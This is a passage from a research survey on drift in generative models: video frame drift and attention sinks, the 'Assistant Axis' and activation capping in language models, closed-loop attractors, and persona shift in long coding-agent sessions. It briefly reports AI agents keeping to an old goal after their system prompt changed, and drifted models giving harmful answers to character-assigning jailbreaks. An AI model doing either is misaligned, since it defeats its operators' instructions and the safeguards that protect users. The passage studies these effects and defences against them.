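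Next, the researchers blocked the 20% of attention heads that attended most to the opening. The subject's appearance visibly drifted within five seconds, a length the model normally handles well. Blocking the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had no visible effect. This is much better evidence than a falling attention curve, because they removed the supposed cause of stability and the subject then drifted.

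The same heads acted as anchors across prompts and noise levels. The original model, which generates all frames at once, had a similar division among its heads, so the division apparently came from pretraining on ordinary video, before the model was converted into an autoregressive generator.

Yi and colleagues had reported that most heads in Self Forcing give substantial weight to early and middle frames. Both findings can be true, because Yi and colleagues measured how heads divide their attention among earlier frames, whereas Yu and colleagues also included the current frames. A head can give most of its attention to the current frames and still divide the rest evenly among earlier ones.

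In the five-second clips, the ordinary sink, which gives every head access to the opening, reduced the motion score from 65 to 37. Yu and colleagues suggest that copying a clean, static opening is an easy way for the model to satisfy the teacher model during training. Their remedy gives only the anchor heads access to the opening and adds a penalty when the opening influences motion. On 30-second videos made with Self Forcing, this raised the motion score from 35.7 to 73.1. The loss of picture quality was 4.03, compared with 3.40 for the ordinary sink and 7.23 for no sink.

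Choosing the right heads mattered more for motion than for drift. When the researchers gave access to an equal number of heads picked at random from the whole network, picture quality fell by only 3.25, but the motion score dropped to 34.7. Drift may have been low because little in the videos moved.

### When the video jumps back

A strong anchor can also fail in the opposite way to drift, with the video suddenly returning to its opening scene. *LoL* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this sink collapse, and it is the kind of sudden jump that *Helios* describes. *LoL* found collapses at exactly the same points, about 33 and 50 seconds into the video, in both LongLive and Self-Forcing++, which was trained differently. Neither the prompt nor the random noise made any difference.

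Such regularity is hard to explain as an accumulation of errors, which would vary from video to video. The cause lies in rotary position encoding, a common way of telling a transformer how far apart two items are. It rotates parts of each item's key and query by angles that depend on the frame number. Different parts turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. At certain distances many of the hands nearly line up again, and a frame 33 seconds away can look close to the opening. Cui and colleagues measure the alignment as

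C(Δ) = |(1/K) Σ exp(iω_kΔ)|,

where Δ is the distance in frames, K is the number of hands, and ω_k is the speed of hand k. C is 1 when all the hands line up. Collapses occurred almost exactly at local peaks of C, when nearly all the heads in a layer attended strongly to the opening at once.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the speeds of the clock's hands. Changing one hand did not help, and changing them all together only moved the collapses to other times. Giving each attention head slightly different speeds worked, and the benefit grew with the number of heads altered. In LongLive, this reduced the average sudden return toward the opening frames from 30.5 to 3.9 without reducing motion. The researchers then generated videos up to 12 hours long.

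Ye, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *DySink* that a video's first frames become an outdated reference when the scene has legitimately changed. Their system retrieves the earlier frames that look most like the recent ones, and drops a retrieved block in any layer where too many attention heads give it more weight than recent frames. On 50-second videos it had a motion score of 67.7, compared with 42.4 for LongLive, and nearly the same picture quality. But retrieving frames by resemblance risks preserving identity drift, because if a jacket has already turned orange, the best match may be another frame with an orange jacket.

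### Is a system prompt like a sink frame?

Sink tokens and sink frames share a name but have different functions. Yu and colleagues describe the sink tokens in language models as "no-ops", places where a head can put attention without doing much. Sink frames contain the face, clothes and colours that the video should preserve. A system prompt resembles a sink frame more closely than a sink token does, because it also remains available throughout and contains what the model should maintain.

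A system prompt and a video's opening frames can both remain available and still fail to prevent drift, but probably for different reasons. As a conversation grows, the system prompt shares the model's attention with more text. LongLive's attention always covers 12 compressed frames, three of them from the opening, so evenly spread attention would give the opening a quarter of the weight whether the video had run for ten seconds or two minutes. Dilution as the video gets longer therefore can't explain why LongLive's subjects drift. A more likely cause is the other nine frames, which may already have drifted.

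Attention sinks also complicate the evidence from Li and colleagues. A system prompt sits at the start of the context, where language models put surplus attention. Some of the prompt's measured share of attention could be this surplus, so a fall in π need not mean that the instruction had less influence. Blocking particular heads, as Yu and colleagues did in video, would be a better way to find out which parts of a language model maintain its persona.

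Video provides a clearer example of a prompt that is present but loses to the history. In LongLive, the user can change the text prompt halfway through, and every new chunk then receives the new prompt. Yet the model often ignored it or responded late. *LONGLIVE* attributes this to the cache, whose entries still carry traces of the old prompt from when the model wrote them. Three ways of handling the cache gave these results in ten-second videos with a switch in the middle:

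| Cache at the switch | Match with the prompts | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it unchanged | 25.92 | 93.69 |
| Empty it | 28.95 | 89.59 |
| Rebuild it from the same frames with the new prompt | 27.87 | 94.04 |

In LongLive, rebuilding the cache restored most of the model's adherence to the new prompt without changing any frame the viewer had already seen. The old prompt had survived in the cache, the network's internal record of those frames. Some agents in the study by Menon and colleagues also kept to an old goal after their system prompt changed, but their visible transcript contained support for that goal, whereas the frames in LongLive were compatible with either prompt.

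### A direction for the default persona

Attention shows where a model gets its information, but not what character it is playing. *The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, looks for the character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from gamer and oracle to hive, with the help of another language model. Each role had five prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each, giving 1,200 answers per role.
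2. A judge model labelled how fully each answer played the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.
3. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers to get one vector per role.
4. They did the same for answers in which the model behaved normally, with a neutral system prompt or none.
5. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average of the normal answers.

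The result is the Assistant Axis, a direction v pointing from the other characters toward the default assistant. A model's position on this axis at any moment is the projection ⟨h, v⟩ of its activations h onto v. A lower value means the model is less like the assistant.

The researchers also looked for the main ways the role vectors differed, without assuming any such direction. Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation. The largest dimension ran from characters like ghosts and bards to reviewers and consultants, and was very similar in all three models. The default assistant was almost at one end. The main dimensions were nearly identical in the version of Gemma that had not yet been trained as an assistant and the version that had. This fits the theory that a model infers its character from the characters in its training text.

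To test whether the axis affects behavior, the researchers added it to or subtracted it from the models' activations while the models wrote. When pushed away from the assistant, Qwen no longer introduced itself as a language model when playing an economist and instead claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Models pushed further often became mystical or theatrical. Pushing models toward the assistant reduced harmful answers to jailbreak prompts that assign a character likely to comply with harmful requests.

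### The latest message matters most

The researchers then followed the models through conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. They ran 100 conversations in each of four domains and repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user. In coding and writing help, the models being tested stayed in the assistant's range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, all three of the tested models drifted far from it. The coding result seems at odds with the shift in manner that Ding and colleagues found after real coding sessions, but a model can change its manner without moving along this axis.

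In a regression on 15,000 user messages, the content of a message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in the change from its previous answer. This suggests that each message mostly sets the position afresh rather than pushing the model a little further from where it already was.

This favours inference from context over slow accumulation, though less strongly than it first appears. The messages came from very different kinds of conversation, so any sign that a message belonged to a therapy session would help predict a low position, even if the drift had built up over earlier turns. The user's messages also responded to what the model had said. Sending the same message after several different histories would separate the two explanations.

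The drift can reverse. In one case, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its activations moved far from the assistant persona. Several ordinary requests for explanations brought them back into the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier harmful questions, but when it was then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused half the time, even though the jailbreak was still in its context.

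The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default assistant character, which helps predict harmful answers but doesn't identify the character it has adopted. The researchers put Qwen into various roles and then asked it a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the assistant, the more often its second answer, to the harmful question, was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

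### Putting a floor under the assistant

Activation capping uses the axis to limit drift. At each chosen layer, the software replaces the activations h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest position it allows. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. If the position is 12, nothing changes. If it is 6, the software adds 4v and brings it up to 10. Everything at right angles to the axis stays the same, so the content of the answer can still vary.

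The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of their recorded positions, which was close to the average for normal assistant answers. They capped eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, all in the later part of each network. Harmful answers to jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a replayed conversation where Llama's answers had drifted into endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, the capped model's answer acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

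The researchers chose the layers and limits that gave the best trade-off on the same kinds of tests that they report, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. None of the four ability tests measures how well the model plays a character that the user legitimately wants, which is the ability one would expect capping to harm. The 60% figure is for jailbreaks, which impose a character at once. The evidence that capping stops gradual drift comes from a handful of replayed conversations.

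None of the three models used long reasoning in the study (Qwen can, but the researchers turned it off), and none was a frontier model even when the study appeared. It is still uncertain whether the same axis governs the personas of current systems.

### Repairing the cache

Reference Forcing corrects video drift in a very different way. Zhao and colleagues noticed that in LongLive, the opening frames, which are free of drift, share a softmax with the recent frames, which carry the motion. More attention to the opening frames therefore means less to the recent ones, and the video starts to freeze.

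They therefore add a second attention path that looks only at the opening:

y = y_cache + γ · w · y_anchor.

Here y_cache is the ordinary output, y_anchor comes from the opening frames, γ is a fixed strength, and w is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network learns for each small region of the picture. The gate opens, for example, for an astronaut who was there from the start, and closes for someone who walks in later, so that the newcomer doesn't take on the colours of unrelated things in the opening frames.

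A second step repairs the cache itself. For each region of an older chunk, the software looks for the region of the opening with the most similar key, and accepts the pair only if each is the other's best match. It then moves the cached value V toward the opening's value V₀:

V_new = V + w(V₀ − V).

With w = 0.8, the value moves 80% of the way. The software doesn't correct the newest chunk, because doing so makes the video flicker.

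The two steps work much better together. In one-minute videos, the extra path alone raised the subject's similarity to the first frame by 0.044 over the last 20 seconds, but reduced motion by 15.5%. Repairing values alone added 0.034. Together they added 0.097 and kept LongLive's motion. When Zhao and colleagues instead trained the original attention to favour the opening, consistency rose even more, but motion fell by 35.9%.

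The repair also helps to locate the drift. Correcting only the values improved consistency, but correcting the keys as well made it worse. The network apparently still attended to the right part of the astronaut in its history but retrieved the wrong appearance from it. This supports Shin and colleagues' argument that drift enters new chunks through the cache.

Reference Forcing reduces identity drift but doesn't eliminate it. After the first five seconds, its subjects' similarity to the opening still falls about 70% as much as it does with LongLive. In a seven-person study, participants preferred its consistency to LongLive's in 76% of comparisons.

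### Where each correction finds the right identity

Both methods change a network's internal numbers while it runs, but they get their reference from different places.

| | Reference Forcing | Activation capping |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right identity | The first chunk of the same video | An average over many earlier answers, the same for every conversation |
| What it changes | Attention output and cached values | Activations in 8 or 16 layers |
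| When it acts | Where the picture matches the opening | When the model falls below a set position |
| What it can't restore | Anything that first appears later | A role that the system prompt assigned |

Reference Forcing assumes that the opening of the video is right and that the network's weights contain no record of this particular astronaut. Activation capping assumes that the right character is already in the weights, so it does not use the start of the conversation. If a user has asked the model to play a pirate and it is slipping back into its usual manner, capping would not stop this and might weaken the pirate persona from the first line.

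The corrector that Wang and colleagues trained for Clean Forcing is a closer video counterpart to capping. Like capping, it stores general information about normal output and applies it to every run, which may explain why it improved picture quality much more clearly than it helped preserve a particular subject's identity.

Split-softmax is the closest text counterpart to Reference Forcing, since both strengthen the influence of the opening. But it moves attention weight within a single softmax, as did the version of Reference Forcing that reduced motion by a third. The drop in MMLU scores may have a similar cause, with the system prompt taking attention away from the question. A separate, gated path to the system prompt might avoid this drop.

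Repairing cached values would be harder in a language model than in video, because a joke in the tenth answer has no matching word in "You are a reserved librarian" the way a patch of an astronaut's suit has a matching patch in the first frame. The model's first few answers in character would make a better reference than the prompt, much as Luo and Laban use the first answer to measure drift. Software could record the activations from those answers and pull later activations toward them, which would in effect create a separate axis for each conversation. As with a video's opening frames, this would work only if the early answers were in character, and it would hold back a librarian who was supposed to become less reserved.

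## Closed loops: where models end up when they feed on their own output

Drift could be a build-up of small random changes, or it could move toward whatever the model produces most readily. *Custom Forcing* found a faint sign of the second when its subjects came to look slightly more like generic members of their category. Swapping one history for another shows how the next output responds but not where a long series of outputs ends up, so it can't settle the question. To find out, researchers run models in a closed loop, where each output becomes the next input and little or nothing new arrives from outside.

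### Random walk or attractor

Let x_t be the position of the output after t steps, measured with some embedding. In a random walk,

x_(t+1) = x_t + η_t,

where η is random noise. If the model also has a preferred output a, then

x_(t+1) = x_t + k(a − x_t) + η_t,

where k is the share of the remaining distance that the model covers at each step. The point a is called an attractor.

If two sets of runs start far apart and k is 0.1, the gap between their average positions shrinks to 12% of its original size after 20 steps. In a random walk, it wouldn't shrink at all. So the best test is to start runs from many different places and see whether they end closer together than they began.

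Distance from the starting point is a poor substitute. In both cases it grows at first, and cosine distance eventually levels off, because an output already unrelated to the opening can't become much less related to it.

### Conversations between copies of a model

The best-known attractor in language models appeared in Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. When two copies talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with almost no words. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied in a slightly more positive tone than the other had used.

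Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for such end states more systematically in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Two models argued opposite sides of a controversial topic for 20 turns, and the researchers repeated this for 20 topics. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself. The comparison of endings covers eight models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. (Claude 4.5 Opus debated for only ten turns because of the cost.) The researchers converted each response into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic.

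The debates began in a shared region and then separated by model, with each model's debates ending in their own region. The same happened when both speakers had a neutral role instead of a side to defend. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds also ended in comparable regions.

This is good evidence that a model has a characteristic way of ending a long conversation. It doesn't fully test whether different starting points lead to similar endings, because subtracting the topic average removes much of what distinguished those starting points. A debate about one topic didn't turn into a debate about another, and the endings were alike mostly in manner.

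The study's main measure of separation is also weaker than it looks. For each model A and its nearest neighbour B, it is

S(A) = (average squared distance between endings of A and endings of B) / (average squared distance of A's endings from their own centre).

The repeated runs are better evidence of separation than Ko and Geiping's scores. The eight models scored between 1.50 and 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can never be below 1. Its numerator equals the squared distance between the two centres plus the spread of both sets, so two models with identical sets of endings would score 2. Four of the models scored less than that, which can happen when the neighbour's endings are more tightly grouped than the model's own.

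A judge model also rated the style of each turn. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, scoring 0.331 against 0.116 for Qwen 3.5. Grok was the most adversarial, while Nemotron was both intense and agreeable. When the speakers had no side to defend, their opinions settled at a different level for each model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. This resembles the bounded drift Dongre and colleagues described.

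### An earlier study of nine models

In 2024, Choi and colleagues measured how much models changed during a conversation, but did not look for a state they settled into. They had two copies of a model answer 36 questions that psychologists had designed to bring strangers closer together. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the model filled in 14 psychological questionnaires with the conversation in its context. They then counted how many of 40 scales showed no statistically significant change.

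| Model family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | |

GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, kept only five scales stable. Small models more often said they were an AI. Choi and colleagues suggest that larger models drift more because they invent personal details, such as regrets and family memories, which stay in the conversation history as facts about the speaker. This explanation fits the theory that a model infers its character from context, and here the model wrote much of that context itself.

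Assigning a persona raised the count for the largest Llama model from 7 to 10 or 16, depending on the type of persona, but changed GPT-4o's count from 5 to 2 or 6. A high count can reflect noise as well as stability, since a scale that varies a lot from run to run is less likely to show a significant change. Some of the movement may also have been appropriate, because the questions are meant to change how people who answer them together feel about each other.

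### Describing a picture and redrawing it

The closest thing to a single experiment across both media is a loop in which one model describes a picture and another redraws it from the description. Each step depends only on the previous output, with no growing history and no opening frame or system prompt to return to. The loop therefore shows what happens to content without a fixed reference.

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) ran a loop in which Stable Diffusion XL drew an image from a prompt and LLaVA described the image to produce the next prompt. They used a search algorithm to find 100 starting prompts that were as different as possible. They ran each prompt for 100 rounds at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, for a total of 700 runs. One run began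 with a prime minister studying plans for a peace deal. The picture became people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious room decorated in red.

The distance from the original prompt levelled off at about 0.85 to 0.87, which shows only that little of the original was left. The final images are more informative, because runs that started from unrelated prompts arrived at the same few kinds of picture, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call this "visual elevator music". A random walk seems unlikely to produce such convergence.

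Their count of 12 motifs is less certain. The clustering method divides any set of points into groups, and the researchers chose the number of groups by finding where adding more stopped helping much. This gave roughly 15 to 20 groups for most single temperature settings but 12 for all the settings together, and the pooled endings can't really contain fewer distinct groups than some of their parts do. Since seven runs started from each prompt, a more direct test would be whether endings from the same prompt are closer together than endings from different prompts.

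The motifs may not be permanent either. In a few runs of 1,000 rounds, the picture at round 100 seemed to persist, though the researchers did not analyse long runs systematically. According to a press release reproduced in Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, some long runs suddenly switched to another generic motif after several hundred rounds. So there are probably several attractors, and random variation occasionally moves a run between them.

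A likely reason for the convergence is that a short description leaves out details, which the image model then has to fill in. If an unusual detail has a 95% chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving 100 rounds is about 0.6%. Its replacement will usually be a common detail, which lasts longer because it is easier to describe and redraw. Hintze and colleagues point out that a story retold from memory by one person after another similarly drifts toward what people already expect. Theoretical work on such chains finds the same drift.

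It is harder to say which of the two models supplies the preference. Hintze and colleagues tested four describing models with four image models and found that the describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed per step, while the image model accounted for 0.2%. But they measured change between successive prompts, which the describing model writes, so the comparison favours that model. They also measured how large the changes were, not where they led.

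### What the loop does to people

Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, ran a similar loop with pictures of people. They told the describing model to cover only the person's activity or emotion, in at most 60 words. A prompt such as "a person feeling happy" leaves age and sex open. The people in the redrawn pictures tended to be younger, and those in the pictures of emotions were also more often female-presenting. The outputs settled so quickly that the main experiments used one loop.

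This is closer to identity drift than the lighthouses are, because the loop kept what it was instructed to keep but changed the person. However, the results describe groups of pictures and don't follow one person's face through many rounds.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Saying the Unsaid*, asked whether different companies' systems lose the same things. They began with descriptions of 400 pairs of common objects side by side and ran five rounds three times for each pair. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and DALL·E 3, 246 pairs broke down at some point, for instance because a cow became a pig. Even a single object disappeared or changed in about a quarter of cases.

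The share of rounds in which both objects survived correlated at about 0.5 between any two of the three systems tested, from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen. The systems therefore tend to preserve some of the same pairs, perhaps because they trained on similar pictures, but a correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The two objects' similarity in meaning or appearance only very weakly predicted whether both survived.

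Some loops never settle on a single picture. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found repeating cycles, averaging between 1.6 and 2.0 per run depending on the type of starting photograph. Ko and Geiping cite a similar result in text, where a model that repeatedly paraphrased its own output ended up alternating between two versions. The 2024 study also shows that similarity scores can mislead. Of its six categories, photographs of toilets were the most stable by overall similarity, yet from the tenth round onward fewer than 40% of those pictures still contained a toilet.

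### Edits that redraw everything

Repeated image editing is a closed loop with an instruction at every turn. Many editors redraw the whole picture even if the user only wants to change the colour of a bottle. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Banana*, observed that the parts nobody asked to change gradually take on the texture and style the generator tends to produce. They call this prior-induced editing drift, and it can happen even when each result looks flawless by itself.

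Meanwhile, a standard fidelity score went up. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE),

where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between two pictures. The software compares the picture before and after each edit, and counts only the pixels that changed least, which it takes to be the background. If the background changes half as much at one edit as at the edit before, by this squared measure, the score rises by 3 points, however far the picture has moved from the original. It is the same trap as comparing each video frame only with its neighbour.

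The rising score also suggests that the picture is being pulled toward an attractor. Such a pull produces smaller steps as the picture gets closer, whereas the steps in a random walk stay the same size. Once the background looks like something the generator would draw, redrawing it changes little. Ye, Zhang and colleagues offer this kind of explanation only as a hypothesis, and their test sessions have just three edits each, so longer sessions could give different results. Their own system's score stayed almost constant. That system cuts out the part to be edited and pastes the result back, so most of the picture never passes through the generator.

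Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, traced the drift to a particular part of the editor. One component, the variational autoencoder or VAE, compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers and later expands it again. The other, a diffusion transformer, makes the edit within that compressed form. The researchers asked two open editors to change nothing, ten times in a row. A perfect editor would return the same picture, so any change is drift, and it splits into two parts:

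Φ(z) − z = [G(z) − z] + [Φ(z) − G(z)].

Here z is the compressed picture, G(z) is the transformer's output from z, and Φ(z) is G(z) after the VAE has expanded and recompressed it. The first bracket is the transformer's contribution and the second is the VAE's.

The researchers then ran each component in a loop without the other. The transformer caused most of the low-frequency drift, which affects colour, tone and overall structure. The VAE added a fairly constant error that mattered more for fine detail. These results differ from earlier work, which had mostly attributed drift to the VAE's repeated compression. Removing that compression preserved detail but sometimes made the colours less stable, so the VAE seems to limit some of the transformer's drift.

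Their correction pulls the average and spread of the low-frequency part back toward a running average from earlier rounds. When the FLUX.2 editor was asked ten times to leave photographs of creatures unchanged, the correction reduced the perceptual difference between the final output and the original from 0.36 to 0.17. For the commercial model Seedream 4.0, where the researchers had to use a separate VAE between edits, the difference fell only from 0.66 to 0.65. Gains in chains of real edits were uneven. After ten rounds with FLUX.2, the correction raised the DINO similarity of a clearly visible object from 0.38 to 0.40 in photographs and from 0.35 to 0.54 in illustrations.

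A correction based on averages can restore a picture's colour balance without any information about whose face it shows. The study locates the source of the drift but doesn't test whether different pictures end up with the same look.

### Scenes that stay the same

Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Stable World*, studied game-like video models in which key presses control movement. They began with a scene in which nothing happened. Neighbouring frames differed only slightly, but frames 10 or 20 apart differed much more, and the scene eventually collapsed into visible damage. In the first version of the paper, they also report that collapse is common when the scene stays much the same and rare when it changes often. This observation is useful, but it is based on example videos rather than a count.

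The growing distance between frames is equally consistent with a random walk, steady drift in one direction, and the early stage of movement toward a particular end state. Comparing unchanging scenes with changing ones is more useful for understanding how errors persist. In an unchanging scene, each frame copies nearly everything from the frames before it, including their flaws. When the player turns a corner, the model has to generate most of the new view from what it learned in training, and the flawed frames soon leave its attention window.

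A change of scene restores picture quality by abandoning the old scene, so it wouldn't help with a face that has to stay the same across the cut. *The Assistant Axis* found a similar effect in conversations, where a few ordinary requests returned a drifted model to its default character. Changing the subject would probably do less to restore an assigned role, because the weights don't store it.

Yang and colleagues also tried to keep a scene stable without changing it. Letting the model attend to 36 or 90 frames instead of nine slowed the damage. Most of the benefit came from a few clean early frames, and keeping just the first three in a nine-frame window made later frames much more stable. But when the player moved on, the model that always kept those frames failed to switch to the new scene.

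Their method, StableWorld, therefore keeps the oldest frame only while the view still matches it. The software matches visual features between the oldest frame and later ones, and discards later frames that show the same view, because these are redundant and more likely to have drifted. On the model Matrix-Game 2.0, the image-quality score rose from 63.4 to 73.5. Subject consistency rose only from 96.5 to 97.0, and it fell slightly on another model, Open-Oasis. Yang and colleagues explain that a collapsed video is nearly static, which keeps its consistency score high.

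### What a second speaker changes

A conversation usually has another participant, who may bring a drifting model back or push it further. Two copies of one model are a poor substitute for a second participant because they have the same tendencies. The debates between different models are more revealing, and Ko and Geiping ran them for 17 pairs. They measured how much closer two models ended up when they debated each other than when each debated its own copy:

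C = 1 − (distance between endings when paired) / (distance between endings with own copies).

On average, pairs closed 23.6% of the gap between them. The pair of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano closed 68%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly farther apart. A different partner therefore changes where a model ends up, but seldom enough to erase the difference between the two models.

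Some models were also influenced more than others. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way toward its partner's usual ending, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. These percentages are probably too high. Both the model's movement and the direction toward its partner are measured from the model's ending with its own copy. If that ending happened to be unusual, the model would appear to approach its partner even without any influence. The style ratings independently support the general finding, since models that debated Claude Haiku commented on the conversation more than they otherwise did. The chatbots in the study by Li, Liu and colleagues similarly adopted their partners' instructions.

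Most of the movement was sideways rather than toward the partner. This sideways displacement was 73% to 89% as large as the distance between the two usual endings, although some of it must be ordinary variation between runs. Opposing speakers did not reliably compromise either. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften their positions, some GPT models that had to oppose a proposal came to support it, and Grok kept an extreme stance throughout. A second speaker makes a conversation's ending harder to predict from either model alone.

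Most long video rollouts have no such partner, only a fixed prompt. Even in an interactive world model, a key press gives the model a direction to turn but no information about what colour the wall was. The player can see that the wall has changed but can't tell the model.

Image editing falls between the two. A user who notices that a red jacket has turned orange can ask for red again, but if the editor redraws the whole picture, the correction also regenerates the face.

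## Records of real use: coding sessions, chatbots and video products

Closed loops leave out most of what fills a history in ordinary use, such as user requests, files and tool output. To study drift with that material present, Ding and colleagues built ContextEcho around 57 sessions that 29 people donated from their own work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The sessions have between 28 and 2,484 user turns each, and 42 of them were compacted at least once.

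### Questioning copies of a session

Ding and colleagues put each question to a fresh copy of a session, cut off at a chosen point. They had 25 questions but relied mainly on five about coding, such as whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (openly personal) to 3 (fully assistant-like) without seeing the history before it.

The control was meaningless filler with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. The drift gap is

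Δ = average score after filler − average score after the real session,

so a positive gap means that the coding session made the answers less assistant-like than filler did.

The main comparison used a single Claude Code session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 messages in all. Models from ten organisations answered at 12 points along it, except for Kimi K2.6, which answered at only one. Of the 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.30 points. These seven cover most of the range:

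| Model | After filler | After the coding session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A small gap doesn't always mean a stable assistant. Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 after filler, so it was already giving personal answers and its score had little room to fall. GPT-4o drifted more by this measure, but its answers after the coding session were still far more assistant-like than those of Opus 4.1 after filler.

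The shift was also fairly narrow. Answers to factual questions, such as 7 times 8, did not change in 21 of the 22 models tested, and the exception was due to missing answers. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.63 for questions like "Are we friends?" and 0.09 for questions like "Who are you?". The models still described themselves as AI systems but talked more freely about tastes and relationships.

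### A shift that arrives early

If drift built up slowly, the gap should be small at first and grow. Ding and colleagues checked this on four Claude models by cutting the same session off after as little as one message, with 25 questions for each cut and type of history:

| Messages in the history | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
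| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by 0.3 to 0.5 either way, so the ups and downs after the 25th message mean little. The first row is the most informative because it shows that one message was enough to shift Sonnet 4.5, and a history that short doesn't allow one mistake to lead to another.

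The larger set of sessions gave the same result. Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions at ten evenly spaced points in each of the 57 sessions, and its average gap was 0.04 points smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Shuffling a session's text, or replacing it with somebody else's session, changed the score by less than 0.02 points. The score therefore depended on the context containing real agent work and very little on the order of events or the particular history, as one would expect if the model infers its character from the context.

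Compaction did not help either. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance for no change. This does not show that drift survives the loss of the old text, because in the main session they took the later measurement 100 messages after each compaction. Sonnet 4.6 needed at most 25 messages to shift, so even a complete reset would have worn off by then.

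The study can show only a limited amount about slow accumulation, partly because most copies held a fixed amount of text, about 30,000 characters, so later copies were not longer than earlier ones. Ding and colleagues repeated part of the study with whole sessions and again found almost no change from beginning to end (0.01 points), but the uncertainty was about 0.18 either way, so a modest trend is still possible.

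The more serious limit is that the models did not write the sessions they were continuing. A Claude model had written the agent's side of the main session, and the other companies' models were reading its work, much like the agents that took over GPT-4o mini's portfolio in the experiments by Menon and colleagues. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this panel for drift in a model's own sessions. Exposure bias concerns a model's own output, so ContextEcho can't exclude an additional, slower drift from that source. It does provide some evidence against such drift. If the original agent's manner had steadily drifted over thousands of messages, later stretches of text should have shifted other models more than early ones, but the later stretches had no greater effect.

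### How much depends on the judge

The size of the gap is less certain than its timing. For Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores gave an average gap of 0.165 points across all 57 sessions. Four other judge models also scored answers from the same study, and their average gaps ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, so the assistant's manner weakened slightly by one judge's scores and strengthened slightly by another's. The consensus of all five judges was 0.037.

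Differences between models held up better. All five judges found more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues added newer models on ten sessions, using the main judge. These models varied widely. Opus 5 had the largest gap in the study, at 1.20, while Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01.

The gap in the larger study also depends on the baseline, at 0.68 compared with an empty conversation but only 0.20 compared with meaningless text. These figures suggest that most of what a user would notice on moving from a new chat to a long session comes from having long text in the context, whatever its content.

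In one test, the models had to output a single shell command with no introduction or formatting, and a program rather than a judge checked the result. Across three sessions, the pass rates of the four Claude models in the panel were between 18 (Opus 4.1) and 53 (Haiku 4.5) percentage points lower after real work than after filler. Even when both answers passed, the one after real work was typically several times longer. The history clearly affected Opus 4.1, even though its drift gap was zero.

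The damage was limited to loosely specified formats. When Sonnet 4.6 had to produce an exact string, the contents of the history made no difference. Newer models often passed strict format tests nearly every time. In continued coding work, the real session improved the next tool call because it contained the relevant file names and error messages.

### What a short reminder does

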